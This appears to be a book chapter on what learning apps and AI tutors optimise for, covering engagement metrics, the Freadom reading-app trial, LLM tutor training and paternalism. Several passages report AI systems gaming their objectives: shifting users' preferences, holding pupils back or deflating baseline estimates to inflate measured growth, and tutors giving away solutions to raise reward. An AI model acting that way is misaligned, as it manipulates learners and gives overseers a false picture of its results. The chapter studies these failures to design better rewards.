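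Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that appealing to impulse is always bad, because content can be both more tempting and more worthwhile. When it is, engagement and benefit rise together for a while. For example, a story that a child can't put down may also be the one that teaches the most new words.

The model is incomplete when applied to learning, because it considers only impulses that keep people on the platform. A pupil facing a hard problem is more likely to have an impulse to stop, and may later wish that she had kept going. The length of a session can therefore overstate its value, as in the model, but can also understate it. A program tuned for engagement would add streaks and leaderboards that prolong easy practice, and would drop problems that pupils avoid but would be glad to have solved.

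### When the program changes the learner

In that model, the considered self wants the same things however long the person uses the app. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines systems that change what people want. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health achieves that better than nagging. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

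A numerical example shows why a system would change a user's preferences. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would rate the first one he sees at −100. Seeing it changes him, and he rates each later one at +100. Three in a row total +100, compared with zero if he sees none. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore show him all three, because the later ratings outweigh the initial loss.

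Having the system plan further ahead doesn't reliably help. A system that plans only one step ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, because later ratings don't count toward its objective. But it also favours clickbait, which raises use today and erodes trust later. A system with a longer horizon accounts for that lost trust, but it also has time to influence users in slower ways.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a system could have when preferences change. The table applies six of them to a learning program.

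| What the program maximizes | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The pupil's rating of each moment at the time | Teaches the pupil to prefer whatever is easiest to supply |
| The pupil's judgement at the end | Counts any change as good if the pupil comes to endorse it |
| What the pupil wanted at the start | Holds a ten-year-old to the interests of an eight-year-old |
| Ratings over time, without altering how preferences would have developed | Cannot help the pupil discover an interest |
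| One standard that someone has chosen as correct | Depends on who chose the standard, and how well |
| Only changes that every possible version of the pupil would prefer to having no program | May permit nothing at all |

Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of AI alignment that account for changes in people's preferences. They found that every definition either encourages unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. That much caution would defeat the purpose of education, which is partly to change what people care about. Carroll and colleagues name educational assistants as a case where influence may be the main benefit.

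A tutoring program also changes the ability it measures, so it can score well in other ways without helping pupils. A program rewarded for accurate predictions can do well by keeping pupils at the same level, because that makes them easiest to predict. If the reward is for growth, a low starting estimate makes growth look larger. For example, when a pupil's true level rises from 50 to 55, a program that first estimated it at 40 would record a gain of 15 points instead of 5. Developers can prevent this by measuring the starting level separately, before the program can influence it.

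### Programs tuned for learning

Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to have software choose lessons by their effect on learning. By the end of 2018, they had published about 40 experiments that compared such a program with another way of ordering the material. The program beat every alternative tested in more than half of the experiments and did clearly worse in only one.

The evidence is weaker for the decisions that matter most in school. Tuned programs succeeded in 11 of 14 experiments on vocabulary and similar pairs, where the program mainly decides when to repeat each word. None of the experiments on topics that build on each other, such as fractions and algebra, found a clear advantage over all the alternatives. In about 70% of the experiments that found a benefit, researchers compared the program only with weak alternatives, such as a random order. Of 15 classroom experiments,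 three found a clear overall advantage and four found one only for weaker students.

Part of the difference may come from how much researchers already knew about the kind of learning involved. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* notes that building theories of learning into the program's model of the student has given positive results. Psychologists have good models of how people forget words, but not of how a poor grasp of fractions affects learning algebra later.

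Two of the 40 or so experiments had goals other than learning. One program reduced the time students spent on each problem, and another raised the number of levels they completed in an educational game. We can't tell from either result whether students learned more.

The adaptive Python course from the previous section is a stronger test than most older ones. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed results for 770 students at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot. For a random half, the program estimated each student's skill from their attempts, code edits and conversations with the chatbot. It then simulated many sequences of easier and harder problems and gave the student the first problem from the sequence with the best predicted performance. The other students got a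 fixed sequence from easy to hard.

After five months, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken without devices. Beginners gained 0.22 SD and students with earlier experience gained almost nothing, although the difference between those two estimates could be due to chance.

Students in both groups completed about the same number of problems, but those with the adaptive sequence spent more time on them and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to this extra engagement. They acknowledge that they didn't randomize engagement, so some other difference between students could explain part of the link. If they are right, the program increased engagement by choosing problems for their expected effect on learning, rather than for their expected effect on engagement.

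### Recommendations in a reading app

Freadom, an Indian app for children aged 3 to 12 who are learning to read English, took the second approach. It offers short illustrated stories, which editors used to choose for each school grade. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) tested whether children would read more if software chose stories to suit their tastes.

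The software scored a child's response to each story as 1 for finishing it, 0.5 for starting it, 0.3 for only opening the description and 0 for skipping it. It learned a set of numbers for each story and each child from past scores, representing hidden features such as how funny a story is and how much the child likes funny ones. It used these to predict the child's score for every story and put the 15 highest in a section called Recommended Story. This scoring rewards browsing, since opening three descriptions without reading any of the stories earns 0.9, almost as much as finishing one.

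The researchers randomly assigned 7,750 regular users to the new system or the editors' choices. Over two weeks in 2021, among those who opened the app, engagement with the personalized section was 60% higher under the new system. Engagement with the whole app was 14% higher, so the children weren't just switching from other sections. The 14% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of seven percentage points.

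The effect was small in absolute terms. Children with personalized recommendations finished an average of 2.25 stories over the two weeks, compared with 1.89 for the others, and read for about two and a half minutes more. The experiment included only children who had already interacted with at least 60 stories, roughly 15% of all users.

The experiment didn't measure whether the additional reading improved the children's English. Agrawal and colleagues say they would have preferred to optimize learning, but found it hard to measure and slow to appear. *Digital interventions and habit formation in educational technology* (2023), a later study of Freadom, describes one possible measure, the app's three to five comprehension questions after each story. These were optional, though, so a program tuned on the answers would learn mostly from children who like quizzes.

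The evidence on variety is also limited. Children who preferred less popular stories gained most from personalization, which showed them more of those stories. The editors' system had shown them much the same selection as everyone else, so personalization made children's selections differ more from one another. It could still have narrowed the range each child saw, for example by showing one child mostly animal stories and another mostly sport, but the experiment didn't test for that.

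Evidence from outside education gives some reason for concern. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments in which recommendations reduced the variety of what people listened to on Spotify, and a study that found a similar effect for online news. In online shopping, recommendations narrowed what each customer bought but had no clear effect on the variety bought overall. As far as Agrawal and colleagues knew, theirs was the first study of variety in digital education. There is still little direct evidence that recommendations narrow learners' subjects or interests, and two weeks of story choices can't show what happens over several years of school.

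A narrower choice isn't always a loss. A seven-year-old who reads thirty stories about horses may learn more English than one who abandons a balanced selection after five. Narrowing is riskier when it limits which subjects a child sees. If a program stops suggesting science to a girl because she skipped two science videos when she was nine, she may never find out whether she likes chemistry.

### Training AI tutors on what students can do afterwards

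Developers of chat tutors face the same choice of training signal. Companies usually train chatbots on people's ratings of individual replies, which favours answers that seem helpful straight away. Since 2025 several research groups have instead rewarded chat tutors for what a student does next.

*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) scored possible tutor replies in mathematics conversations. Half of each score was the predicted chance that the student's next answer would be right, and half was GPT-4o's rating of the teaching, which guarded against replies that made the next step trivially easy. A small model trained on these scores produced replies with a 0.65 predicted chance of a correct next answer, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for human tutors.

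The researchers stress that no real students took part. The same software predicted the answers in both training and the final test, so the model may have partly learned what suits that software. A correct next answer is also a very short-term goal: the pupils with AI help described in the last section got more practice answers right without learning more.

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) used a slightly longer-term reward. Its tutor earned a reward if a simulated student could solve the problem after the whole conversation, minus a penalty for giving away the solution. But the student could still see the tutor's messages during the test. According to *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), stating the answer was the easiest way to raise the part of the reward that depended on the student's success.

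They changed the test in two ways. The simulated student had to solve a new version of the problem, and the software hid everything the tutor had written, leaving only the student's own messages. When the student improved, the reward depended on:

gain = (share solved after − share solved before) ÷ (1 − share solved before)

A student whose success rate rose from 40% of attempts to 70% had a gain of 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5. The researchers measured the initial rate before the conversation, so the tutor couldn't inflate the gain by making the student look weaker at the start.

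Even with this test, the tutor gave away solutions in 61% of conversations. Doing so no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't remove the behavior. The researchers therefore added a penalty for any conversation in which the tutor gave away the solution or said something false.

Training with all these rules more than doubled how often the tutor asked students to justify their reasoning, although the reward did not include this. But the tutor also stopped withdrawing help in ways such as setting work for the student to do alone. Good teachers withdraw help gradually so that students can later manage without it. That benefit comes several problems later, whereas the reward covered only one. The student was also a language model that kept no memory between conversations, so no reward of this kind could have measured retention.

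Trials with real pupils have tested something less ambitious. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British schools. Pupils who chatted with an AI model trained for teaching did at least as well on every outcome measured as those with human tutors. But expert tutors checked each of the model's messages and could rewrite it, so the trial doesn't show how the model would perform without their supervision.

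*Learning to Prompt* (2026) tested a tutor that adjusted its teaching style as feedback came in, using 656 interactions with 359 Dutch high school students. The tutor averaged 0.565 for teaching quality, compared with 0.569 for the existing tutor. It did better in the final week, but that result is based on only 35 interactions. The study's score also measured the quality of the teaching, not what students learned.

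### Choosing better signals

The most direct remedy is to optimize a program for results on unaided tests taken some time after practice. The psychologist Richard Atkinson did this in 1972 with a program that taught German vocabulary. The program estimated which words a learner knew temporarily and which permanently. Only the permanent ones counted toward its objective, because learners would still know them on a later test. Learners who used it did about twice as well as those who got words in random order.

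A developer who uses delayed tests has to include the learners who quit. In the example of easy and hard items, a test given only to those who attended all 12 weeks would show 19.2 units for hard items and 12 for easy ones, though the average learner who started learned about the same either way. Schools can test everyone, but the developer of a home app can't easily test people who have deleted it. Another option is to judge learning and dropout together. *Reinforcement learning for the adaptive scheduling of educational activities* reports that, in an online course, its program compared well with two other ways of assigning work when the researchers considered learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together.

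Waiting months for each test makes tuning slow. Agrawal and colleagues suggest looking for a quick measure that closely tracks the slow one, such as recall a week later in place of exam results at the end of the year. To validate the quick measure, the developer needs past experiments that measured both, and has to check that the versions of the program that raised recall also raised exam results. A correlation between pupils' recall and their exam results isn't enough, because able pupils tend to do well on both. In the Turkish trial, access to GPT-4 raised practice scores and lowered exam scores, so practice scores would have failed this check. The check also needs repeating, since tuning a program on a quick measure may raise it in ways that didn't exist in the earlier experiments.

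Developers can also keep a small random group on the old version for a year or more. Freadom's developer instead launched personalized recommendations for all eligible users after the two-week experiment, so that comparison could not show longer-term effects. If an app had 100,000 learners, kept 5% of them on the old version and gave everyone the same test, its developer could reliably detect a difference of about 0.04 SD. With 7,500 learners, the developer could reliably detect only differences of about 0.15 SD or more, and 0.15 SD was the size of the whole effect in Taipei. Small companies would have to pool their results or run longer experiments with larger comparison groups. Usually nobody knows whether the old version is worse until the comparison has run. If the developer already knew that it was, keeping learners on it would be hard to justify.

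Developers can also make some harder material compulsory to guard against placing learners too low. Chung and colleagues required every student to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module, whatever the program's estimate. This guarantees access to harder work, but measuring its effect also requires varying difficulty at random. In a pilot that did so, harder problems were associated with better exam results among students who already knew some Python, but not among beginners. The analysis included only 28 students, so the pilot is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence of an effect.

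Atkinson also let some learners pick which German words to study. They did 53% better than learners given a random order, while learners using the tuned program did 108% better than the random-order group. People seem to have a useful sense of what they need to practise, but a good model of forgetting seems to be a better guide.

Learners may be better at choosing goals than at choosing the next item. A pupil could set a goal of being ready for algebra by September, and the program could choose the practice. This would give weight to the considered self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. They also suggest that platforms could learn a lot from small amounts of information beyond behaviour. For example, a program could ask a few pupils each week whether yesterday's session was worth the time.

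### Who decides what is good for the learner

All these remedies require someone to define long-term welfare, and critics can fairly object that this is paternalistic. A designer who distinguishes what people do from what they really want can dismiss any unwelcome choice as an impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the considered self has the person's real preferences. But a student who plans to study every evening and then goes out with friends may have made a foolish plan, and going out may be the better choice.

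One reply is that optimizing for engagement also imposes a standard. A developer who tunes for time spent gives full weight to a pupil's every impulse and none to what she says she wants to be able to do next year. A developer who leaves welfare undefined is therefore still deciding for the learner.

Adults already make many of these decisions for children. Schools set a curriculum, and few people think a nine-year-old should be free to give up reading. Parents can look up a curriculum and argue about it, but they usually can't see a program's objective. Publishing the objective, along with the tests used to check it, would answer part of the objection.

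Designers can also limit their definition of welfare to remembering what one has learned and being able to use it without help, which are useful for almost any plan a learner might have. Whether a pupil should spend more time on algebra or on music is much more open to dispute, and the program can leave that to the pupil, the family and the school. Some value judgements remain, since a program that reports only test results may still push families toward subjects that are easy to test.

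Even a goal the learner chose can become a burden. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that held him to his original ambition would make him miserable. A fifteen-year-old who tells a program she wants to be a doctor should therefore get the chemistry she needs and regular chances to say she has changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems can strike acceptable balances of this kind, since people generally manage to help one another without a theory of which preferences count when preferences change.

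The objection is strongest for adults who learn for pleasure. A retired man who spends ten minutes a day on easy Italian exercises may want nothing more than a pleasant ten minutes. A program that made his exercises harder to improve his long-term retention would be serving someone else's idea of his welfare. It could instead offer him harder lessons, explain what he would gain, and keep the easy ones if he declines.
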